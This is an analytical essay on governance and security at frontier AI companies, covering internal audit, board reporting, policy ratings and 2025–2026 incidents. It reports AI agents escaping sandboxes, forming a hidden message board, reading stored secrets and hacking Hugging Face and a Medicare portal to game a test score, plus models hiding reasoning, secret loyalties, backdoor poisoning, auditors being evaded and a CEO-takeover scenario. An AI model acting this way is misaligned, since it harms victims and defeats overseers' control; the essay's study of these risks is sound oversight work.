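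Auditors also struggle to keep up with AI development. They usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover one model and miss the next two or three. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If Anthropic had ordered one on the day it postponed pre-training in November 2026, the results would have arrived around the end of the six-week minimum delay or later. Automated checks could run continuously, but they are expensive to build, handle large amounts of sensitive data, and need checking themselves.

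The proposal also cannot guarantee that internal auditors will be independent. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so the obvious recruits are the company's own safety and security staff, who might then audit controls they had helped to design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a waiting period before such recruits audit those controls. It would also help if the board committee, rather than the chief executive, set the chief audit executive's pay and had to approve any decision to dismiss that executive.

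### Where the head of security should report

The head of security works on security every day and usually learns of a break-in first, whereas internal audit reviews it a few times a year. Whoever the head of security reports to can soften the news before directors hear it.

A product executive is the worst choice to oversee the security team, even though the team would hear about new products early and could build protections into them. The executive would earn praise and probably a bonus for launching on time, and would also decide whether a security problem was serious enough to delay the launch. At a frontier company, the executive in charge of research would have the same conflict, because research staff find strict access rules a nuisance.

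A head of security who reports to the chief executive has enough standing to demand changes from research teams. The chief executive is also responsible for every department and can settle disputes between them. But everything the board hears about security could then pass through the chief executive, as OpenAI's former directors say happened with safety. This arrangement also gives little protection if the threat comes from the chief executive.

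A board committee would be the most independent boss, but it would manage poorly because directors who meet every few weeks cannot make same-day decisions, such as which engineer should fix a server. If they tried, they would also become responsible for the decisions they are supposed to oversee.

The best arrangement is probably for the chief executive and the board committee to share supervision of the head of security. The chief executive would direct the daily work, and the committee would meet the head of security regularly without other managers present. The head of security could call the committee's chair at any time, and the chief executive would need the committee's agreement to dismiss the head of security or cut their pay. Without that last protection, the chief executive could punish a head of security who reported bad news about the chief executive.

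Research on ordinary organisations offers some support for keeping security separate from the teams it protects. In a 2018 study in Accounting, Organizations and Society, Paul Steinbart and three colleagues found that security chiefs who reported outside the IT department tended to have better relations with internal auditors. IT departments differ from frontier research teams, but both have a similar conflict with security because they want systems to be available and easy to use.

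### Whether board attention improves security

Better reporting is worthwhile only if directors use it to make the company safer. Researchers have looked for this effect at ordinary listed companies, mainly by comparing how each company organises oversight with the breaches it reports. The effect is hard to measure this way because a company reports only the breaches it finds.

A company might suffer ten intrusions in a year, but notice and report only three. Its board then sets up a technology committee, which pays for better monitoring and repairs. The next year the company suffers six intrusions, and notices and reports five. Intrusions have fallen by 40 per cent, but reported breaches have risen by two-thirds, so a researcher who counted only reports would conclude that the committee had made security worse.

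In a 2016 paper, Julia Higgs, Robert Pinsker, Thomas Smith and George Young compared US companies with and without a board-level technology committee, using breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. The link came mainly from recently formed committees and from attacks by outsiders, and it weakened as committees became established. New committees may have uncovered breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Alternatively, companies may have set up committees because they already expected to be attacked, in which case the committees reflect a higher risk of attack and did not cause the increase in reported breaches.

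Juhee Kwon, Jackie Rees Ulmer and Tawei Wang found in 2013 that companies whose senior IT executive belonged to the top management team were less likely to report a breach. If these executives also detect more breaches, the true benefit of having them on the team is larger than the reported one. But they may also be better placed to keep a breach quiet, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

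Steinbart and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using organisations' own records. Organisations whose internal auditors and security staff got on well found more weaknesses in their controls and detected more security incidents. This is good evidence that cooperation helps a company see its problems, but not that the company has fewer of them. According to Schuett, earlier work by the same group found that internal audits of IT systems can improve security.

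The evidence on internal audit and risk in general is no stronger. Schuett describes a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample is small, and an audit may make managers feel safer even if it doesn't reduce risk.

These studies provide little evidence about the theft of a frontier model. Ordinary companies often discover a breach because criminals demand a ransom or offer customers' records for sale. An intelligence service that copies a model's weights has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, so the worst thefts are the least likely to appear in the data. Companies and attackers have also changed a great deal since 2014. It seems reasonable to expect attentive directors to improve detection, but the studies do not show how much such directors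 reduce r, the monthly rate of compromise in the earlier formula.

The number of reported breaches leaves out those that staff never detect. To estimate the total, a board can ask internal audit to hire a team of friendly hackers, as Schuett suggests, and count how many of their intrusions staff notice. If the hackers get in ten times and staff catch four, the detection rate is about 40 per cent. Three real intrusions detected in the same year would then suggest seven or eight in total (3 ÷ 0.4). This estimate is rough and probably too low, since a skilled spy is harder to spot than a hired tester.

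### How the companies' own policies score

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 ratings are the most detailed comparison of what AI developers promise on these matters. The researchers, all at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic also scored highest on governance, with 49 per cent, while OpenAI scored 35, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12.

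The table gives the criteria that bear on whether a warning reaches the board. G42 is an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates.

| Company | Risk reports to senior managers and the board | Internal challenge to management | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Channels for speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 90% | 25% |
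| G42 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 90% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less | 75% |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored well for sending reports upwards but much lower for having people who could dispute those reports. No company scored above 50 per cent for internal challenge, and seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less. OpenAI scored 50 per cent because of its Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders may make decisions without the group. Scores for internal audit were lower still, with seven companies at zero and Microsoft highest at 50 per cent. Where internal challenge and audit are weak, a board may receive a polished report and have no independent way to tell whether it is right.

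Companies could govern themselves much better by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company with the best governance provisions found among the twelve companies would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. This gap is larger than in any other part of the ratings. They suggest this is because boards can borrow risk committees and internal audit from banking or aviation, whereas nobody yet has a mature method for measuring the risk of a new AI model.

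The scores should be interpreted with caution. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, and G42 has the second-highest governance score. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and its board has since added a safety and risk committee. The benchmark is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice.

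The main limitation of the ratings is that they assess companies' documents rather than their practice. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for internal audit, although its parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit team, because the policy does not say what that team would do about AI risk. The ratings can also overstate what a company does. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a short policy could score below one that has a well-written policy but does little.

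Directors can tell those two companies apart, though outsiders cannot easily do so. Directors could have internal audit plant a harmless warning with an engineer, like the one about the coding agent, then record how long it takes to reach the board and how much of its original content remains.

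## Sound decisions with weak security

Several AI companies made sensible decisions in 2025 and 2026 that their controls then failed to enforce. Anthropic limited a dangerous model to selected users, but people outside that group were using it on the day of the announcement. OpenAI set up its test agents to run separately and mostly offline, but the agents worked together and broke into another company's systems. There is no public evidence that anyone stole a frontier model's weights in these cases. But the companies often noticed the failures late, and some learned of them from someone else.

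### Anthropic's restricted model and accidental disclosures

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws by itself. The Next Web reports that the company withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Only participants in a limited programme called Project Glasswing were supposed to use it.

A small group in a private online forum gained access the same day. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, and SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised the story. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking, and supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration.

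Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's environment, and that it had seen no sign of activity beyond that environment. The wording suggests that the company learned of the problem from journalists, although it may have had earlier hints. Anthropic had failed to control who used the model, but the weights apparently weren't taken, so it could still end the group's access.

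Restricting the model was a sound decision, but such a restriction gives more people access than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company admits 40 partner organisations, that 25 people at each can log in, and that each of those 1,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of sharing their access during the year. The chance that at least one of them does is then 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000). A board that approves "40 trusted partners" accepts that risk, probably without anyone having calculated it.

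Bearman recounts that in March Anthropic revealed information about its Mythos Preview model earlier than it intended, through a misconfigured content management system, the software a company uses to publish web pages. Later that month the company mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake leaked a model, though competitors may have learned something from the code about how Anthropic builds its agents.

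Bearman sees these lapses as evidence of a low baseline of security at Anthropic. That may be right, but three incidents are a small sample, and reporters were watching the company unusually closely that spring. Other companies have also had lapses. For example, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. A few months before its lapses, Anthropic had received the highest governance score of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated, so good rules for making decisions evidently did not prevent ordinary mistakes in carrying out those decisions.

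### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Google required confidential designs for its AI supercomputers to stay inside the company. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, had legitimate access to some of them. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

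Google missed most of this for about nineteen months. According to the 2024 indictment, the company questioned Ding in early December 2023 about a more recent upload, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Google learned at the end of that month that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing, and only then searched his earlier activity and found the rest. The first discovery was a good reason to look further back, but Google treated it as a single breach of the rules.

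In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four Chinese investment entities.

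The Ding case shows how much an insider can take, even from a company with one of the world's largest security teams. Ding removed thousands of pages over eleven months in a theft that the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A trained spy would presumably do better. After the August ruling, the case is poor evidence that China's government steals AI secrets, although people still cite it for that. The sentence and the sanctions may deter others, but they cannot retrieve any copies that Ding passed on.

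### Unauthorised changes to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI had an integrity failure, meaning an unauthorized change to a system rather than a theft. Like most chatbots, xAI's Grok follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. Staff were supposed to get changes to this prompt reviewed. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed it, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking.

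On 14 May 2025 somebody changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and users of the social network X noticed within hours. The next day xAI said the change was unauthorised, broke its policies and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

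xAI removed the offending line in February, but in May someone was still able to bypass the review. The public noticed both changes because they were clumsy. A subtler change, such as a slight preference for one side in answers about an election, might have lasted much longer. Outsiders have only xAI's word that nobody senior approved the May change, because the company did not name the person responsible.

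### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident in the summer of 2026 is the best documented of these cases. The company was training and testing agents inside sandboxes, and many of them were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. But the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found notes there and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet.

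OpenAI's staff had several chances to understand what was happening. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the message board during a test of their hacking ability, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

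The agents' activity then overloaded the shared service, which crashed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, removed the agents' access and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant, although the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

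Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the hosting company Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. They were trying to solve the test, not to hurt the company. According to METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that investigated the agents' behaviour, the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI later found that its scoring program did not make the check the agents were trying to fool.

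Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that revealed OpenAI's role in the break-in. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by then agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and made its role public on 21 July.

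OpenAI wrote that the teams handling the response reported regularly to executive leadership, and that its repairs went through its established safety governance, which includes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's account gives the times of many technical events to the minute but not the date when directors first heard about the incident. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the board helped shape the response or approved it afterwards.

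In response, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model most responsible and paused some of its frontier training. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

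The outside review left out the decisions that matter most for governance. According to METR (2026), three unpaid researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process. They learned a great deal about the agents, some 1,200 of which had exchanged about 70,000 messages. But people chose to keep going in late June and to restart in July, and the public knows about those choices mainly from OpenAI. That may change, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

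### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, while those warnings were going unheeded, an OpenAI agent opened public and restricted files linked to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this from OpenAI on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026). That was fifteen days after OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face incident.

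OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate data and file names but no patient records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

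A delay like this includes the time a company takes to discover a breach, because its monitoring failed, and the time its managers then choose to take before telling the victim. A board should ask when the company discovered the breach and when it told the victim, because better software would shorten only the time to discovery. Emails and text messages published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the Australian government was slow too.

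### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of past evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which a Claude model had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's live systems. Anthropic had not noticed any of the four in its routine reading of test results.

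Incidents this rare, four in 141,000 transcripts, are very hard to find by chance. A reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts (1,410) would have had just under a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. Anthropic found them because it searched every transcript and knew what to look for, though its first count still missed one.

OpenAI had a similar problem with an outside evaluator. By OpenAI's later account, a testing company called Irregular told it on 29 July about an exercise in which OpenAI's models were supposed to attack a simulated target. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. In one test the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain, so a model told to attack the target could reach somebody's real site. Meta also disclosed that summer that its models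 had hacked real systems during testing.

### Where the controls broke

The table compares six of the cases. It leaves out Anthropic's two accidental disclosures, which involved no intruder.

| Case | Decision in force | What defeated it | First to recognise the problem | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Only selected partners may use the model | A contractor's access | Journalists, apparently | Two weeks after the access began |
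| Google, 2022–2023 | Designs stay inside the company | An employee with legitimate access | Google, after about 19 months | Arrest in March 2024 |
| Grok, May 2025 | Staff review every change to the prompt | Somebody bypassed the review | Users of X | Within hours |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents work separately, without open internet access | Agents exploited a shared service | An OpenAI team in part; Hugging Face for the break-in | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
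| Medicare, June 2026 | The agent had no authority to open restricted files | The agent opened them anyway | OpenAI told the government | 10 September |
| Anthropic's old tests | Models attack only simulated targets | An outside test environment had internet access | Anthropic, by searching its records | In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure |

Contractors were involved in the Mythos case, in Anthropic's four test incidents and in the exercise at Irregular. AI companies cannot simply stop using them, because outside evaluators are more independent than the company's own staff and often know more about hacking. But a company's access rules and monitoring tend not to extend beyond its own network. The company may assume the contractor has sealed the test environment, while the contractor assumes the model will do only what the instructions describe. A company could require contractors to prove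 before each test that the environment is sealed, and to report anything odd within a day.

Companies also treated tests as safer than real use. OpenAI had a good reason to remove many safeguards from its hacking tests, since it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. But this meant instructing some of its most capable models to break into things while they had fewer restraints. OpenAI's reasoning monitors already covered most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that a model can be over 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings when it runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

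The warnings at OpenAI were easy to underrate because each looked like a small technical problem. One team saw agents misbehaving in training, another dealt with a network alert, and a third repaired a crashed service. The third team did its job well by the usual standards, finding the intruder, closing the known gaps and restoring the service within two days. But it treated the agents like a faulty program and did not ask what they would try next.

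Late disclosure harms the direct victim, who cannot change passwords or check for damage before learning of the breach. Other companies also lose time. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed the problem publicly. If OpenAI had understood and disclosed it in late May, Anthropic might have found its own cases almost two months sooner.

### What a better board could have prevented

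If OpenAI's directors had known everything that anyone in the company knew, they would have had a reason to act from late May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. With the same knowledge, Google's directors would have had no reason to act until December 2023, because nobody there had noticed the uploads before then. Anthropic's directors would probably have had no reason to act in the Mythos case, unless the company had hints that it has not disclosed.

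By this test, OpenAI's failure was largely one of governance, though not because its directors made a bad decision; they may never have had one to make. Ordinary reporting would have been too slow in any case. The hypothetical warning in the previous section took about ten and a half weeks to reach a board committee. At that speed, a warning sent on 26 May would have arrived around 8 August, four weeks after the break-in began.

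A board can do much more by deciding in advance what junior staff must do. An on-call engineer who considers stopping a test has to weigh the cost of a pause (C) against the harm if the alert is real and nobody acts (H), given the probability that the alert is real (p). The engineer should pause when p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause costs $200,000 and that a real incident would do $20 million of damage, of which only $1 million would fall on the company. An engineer who counts all the damage should pause whenever the alert has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real, but one who counts only the company's share will wait until the chance exceeds 20 per cent. The engineer's manager will probably complain about a pause, while the victim of a missed attack may be a company the engineer has never dealt with. With a standing order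 from the board, the engineer doesn't have to make this comparison in the middle of the night.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule will produce many false alarms, since about 99 in 100 pauses near the 1 per cent threshold would prove unnecessary. Researchers with deadlines will press for exceptions, and the rule will weaken within months unless directors support the staff who ordered the pauses.

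The decision to restart deserves at least as much attention as the decision to stop. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, it knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but the people responsible did not know about the message board. A rule could have required someone outside the research and security teams to approve any restart, after hearing from everyone who had seen the agents misbehave. This would have delayed the tests by a few days, but it might have revealed the May observation.

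Other failures were technical, and no board could have prevented them directly. The agents at OpenAI exploited previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure. Directors also cannot be expected to spot a wrong setting in a website's publishing software, but they can fund the independent layers of protection that RAND recommends.

The remaining cases are mixed. Anthropic's directors could not have known that a particular contractor's employee would share access, but before approving a restricted release they could have asked how many people could log in and how the company would detect an unauthorized user. At xAI, the February incident had already shown that one person could change Grok's instructions, and a board that asked for a proper fix might have prevented the May incident. Google's directors could have asked how long an engineer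 could keep copying documents before anyone noticed, and a hired tester could have given them an estimate.

### How reassuring the outcomes are

A defender of the companies could fairly say that all these problems were discovered, did limited harm and led to fixes. The users of Mythos Preview were apparently not interested in hacking, the agent in the Medicare portal saw no patient records, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and a few tried to obstruct the transfer of private data. Engineers in many industries learn most of what they know about safety from near misses like these. OpenAI's openness also helped Anthropic find its own cases.

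Much of this is true, and it is a good reason not to treat any one incident as a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence that the companies' controls work. Hugging Face caught the intruder in its own systems, journalists exposed the access to Mythos Preview, and ordinary users spotted both changes to Grok. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after the threat had been contained and somebody had alerted the FBI.

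The harm was limited mainly because the people and agents involved had modest aims. A criminal group with two weeks' access to Mythos Preview would have used it for more harmful purposes, and OpenAI's agents were only optimizing for a better test score. The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the OpenAI incident in September and concluded that stopping it gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

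The known cases also make the companies look safer than they are, because skilled thieves are the least likely to be among them. If companies suffered ten clumsy intrusions and ten skilled ones, but detected nine of the clumsy ones and only one of the skilled ones, the public could conclude from the known cases that skilled attackers are rare.

The repairs are the most encouraging part of the record, but a repair can be announced before it is complete. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. Six days later, they found a version of the model they had missed.

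## Strong security with unaccountable leaders

A company could fix every weakness in those cases and still be dangerous, because its security staff work for the people who run it. Locked rooms, access rules and monitoring restrain outsiders and ordinary employees, but do much less to restrain a chief executive who can change the rules, choose who enforces them and dismiss anyone who objects.

Better security can increase an unaccountable leader's power. Leaks soon give rivals roughly what a company has, but without them, whoever controls access to its best model has something nobody else can use. Compartmentalisation also leaves fewer employees able to notice misuse, while the chief executive can usually still ask about every team's work. Weak security is still undesirable, because a thief is unaccountable too, but it matters more who can overrule security measures as they become tighter.

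### How AI could replace people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group or even one person could use AI to seize control of a state. Dictators today still need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, stall or warn somebody. The report describes three ways AI could remove that check. All three require AI that surpasses human experts at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. No such AI existed in April 2025, but the gap has since narrowed, at least in hacking, where OpenAI now rates two of its models Critical.

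One way leaders can escape accountability is to replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. In Forethought's example, a company trains an AI system to do the work of senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but managers overrule them, arguing that these would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders that a human engineer might have refused. A military version could obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

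Models may side with their bosses even when nobody tells them to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should invest. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, and cutting investment would help to reach it. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget, while those that reported to an outside auditor recommended cutting 4.3 points more. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but a follow-up found a clearer one. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 12.2 points more when the bonus would go to the chief executive, and 4.2 points more when it would go to another executive.

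These effects are modest, the models tested were mostly small or old, and three of the eight showed no significant effect. Still, directors should care who an AI system "reports to" if it drafts their board papers. In one trial, the model concluded in its private reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus, but left this out of its advice.

A secret loyalty removes the need for consent from the institutions that adopt the AI. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular party's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper includes AI company executives among the possible beneficiaries. An army that would not knowingly buy robots loyal to a chief executive might buy robots that appear to obey the law, and these could replace soldiers who would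 have refused to join a coup. A secretly loyal model that helps to build its successor could also pass the loyalty on.

The nearest public example of a secret loyalty is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering political questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that xAI called this unintended. If so, it was not fully a secret loyalty, because those are instilled on purpose, but it gives an idea of what one might look like.

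Exclusive access is dangerous even if no government or army adopts the AI. A leader with sole access to a far more capable model does not have to recruit strategists, hackers, lawyers or weapons engineers, any of whom might talk. Forethought expects such access to become concentrated in fewer companies, and among fewer people within each. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use, arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability, and could then assign more computing power to private projects. Exclusive access also worsens the other two dangers, since the model could help its user plant secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.

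### A scenario of a chief executive taking power

A fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines all three. In July 2027 the chief executive of OpenBrain, which has a clear lead over its rivals, fears that the government will push him aside. AI agents already do most of the company's research. He has a private model that refuses nothing and keeps no record of their conversations, and he discusses with it how to make the company's AI secretly loyal to him. The main obstacle is the automated monitoring that the company set up mainly to catch spies and hackers.

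He acts in August. He already holds many permissions, and he gets the rest by telling a few submissive employees that he is quietly investigating insider threats. The story is believable because the company has just discovered Chinese spies. Copies of his assistant retrain the company's models on doctored data while some monitors are switched off.

The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but the models are already loyal to him. They talk committee members out of seizing more control, pass their loyalty on to their successors and deceive the auditors whom rival companies insist on sending. By the end of 2028, the models are spreading through the economy and the armed forces. The chief executive later rules through an elected president.

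Security measures help him twice in this story. He uses the hunt for spies as his excuse, and secrecy between teams stops anyone from working out what he is doing.

Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. They think the chance is higher if small groups are included. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 per cent, for example, the 2 to 20 per cent range would become 1.4 to 14 per cent overall. These numbers are personal judgements, not measurements, and the tenfold range among colleagues shows how little evidence there is.

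The scenario also assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company is well ahead, and that its chief executive wants power and is willing to take it. The AI Futures Project admits to some tension between the first two assumptions and thinks the first may well be false. The chief executive would also be at risk, because he couldn't reliably tell an AI that serves him from one that is using him.

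### Tampering without theft

RAND's scale covers only confidentiality, so OpenBrain could have scored well on it throughout. Its chief executive compromised the models' integrity by secretly retraining them, but he stole nothing. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that nobody has written an equivalent framework for integrity.

Some of the best defences against theft, such as limits on outgoing data, work because a thief has to move a huge file out of the building. They don't stop a senior employee from tampering with a model by adding a small file to its training set. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, the documents come to little more than a megabyte of text, while the 2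 terabytes of weights in the earlier example are over a million times larger.

Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker facing a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text would need to add a thousand times as much, which would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Unlike an outsider, who plants text on public websites and has to hope that it gets through, an insider can study the filters first or add the text at a later stage of training, where the company may check less carefully.

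Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones. But they single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might catch them.

A hash is a short code computed from a model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. Comparing hashes would reveal that someone had swapped a finished model for a doctored one. During training, however, the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. If an executive tampers with the training data, a hash taken afterwards will match the corrupted model. A full record of every training step would make such tampering detectable, but it would take an enormous amount of storage.

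### What audits for secret loyalties have found

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a loyalty in a model and checking whether an auditor can find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to favour a particular politician. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and to behave like ordinary assistants otherwise. The models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in no more than 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that were not meant to.

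Auditors then tried five ways to expose the loyalty, including asking direct questions and starting the model's answer for it. They could talk to the models but not inspect their weights. They tried each method 30 times on each model.

| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate for any method on the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| The hidden objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% |
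| The situation that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's identity, but not the trigger | 17% |

An automated auditing agent did little better. Even when given the identity of the politician and the trigger, it brought out the behaviour in only 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations. The smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations before it was trained to be loyal, so these answers were weak evidence of that training.

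Checking the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from a training set in which one in eight was poisoned. It gave seven the highest level of concern, and five of those were poisoned. The sample should have contained about twelve poisoned conversations, so the model probably missed more than half, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. When about 3 per cent of the training set was poisoned, the model gave three conversations the highest level of concern, and one of them was poisoned.

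These results come from small models with a crude, narrow loyalty, and a skilled attacker could hide one better. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, a technique whose poisoned data got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked. Auditors could also do better by examining a model's internal calculations, which Lamerton and Roger did not try. AuditBench, built by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a broader test of auditing methods. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it does not reveal when asked.

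Comparing a model's answers may detect a secret loyalty better than asking the model whether it has one. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* reports a weekend exercise in July 2026 that gave one small model pairs of business problems that were identical except for the company's name. The model denied having any loyalty but gave the favoured company gentler advice. The method makes sense, but one person's test of one model is weak evidence.

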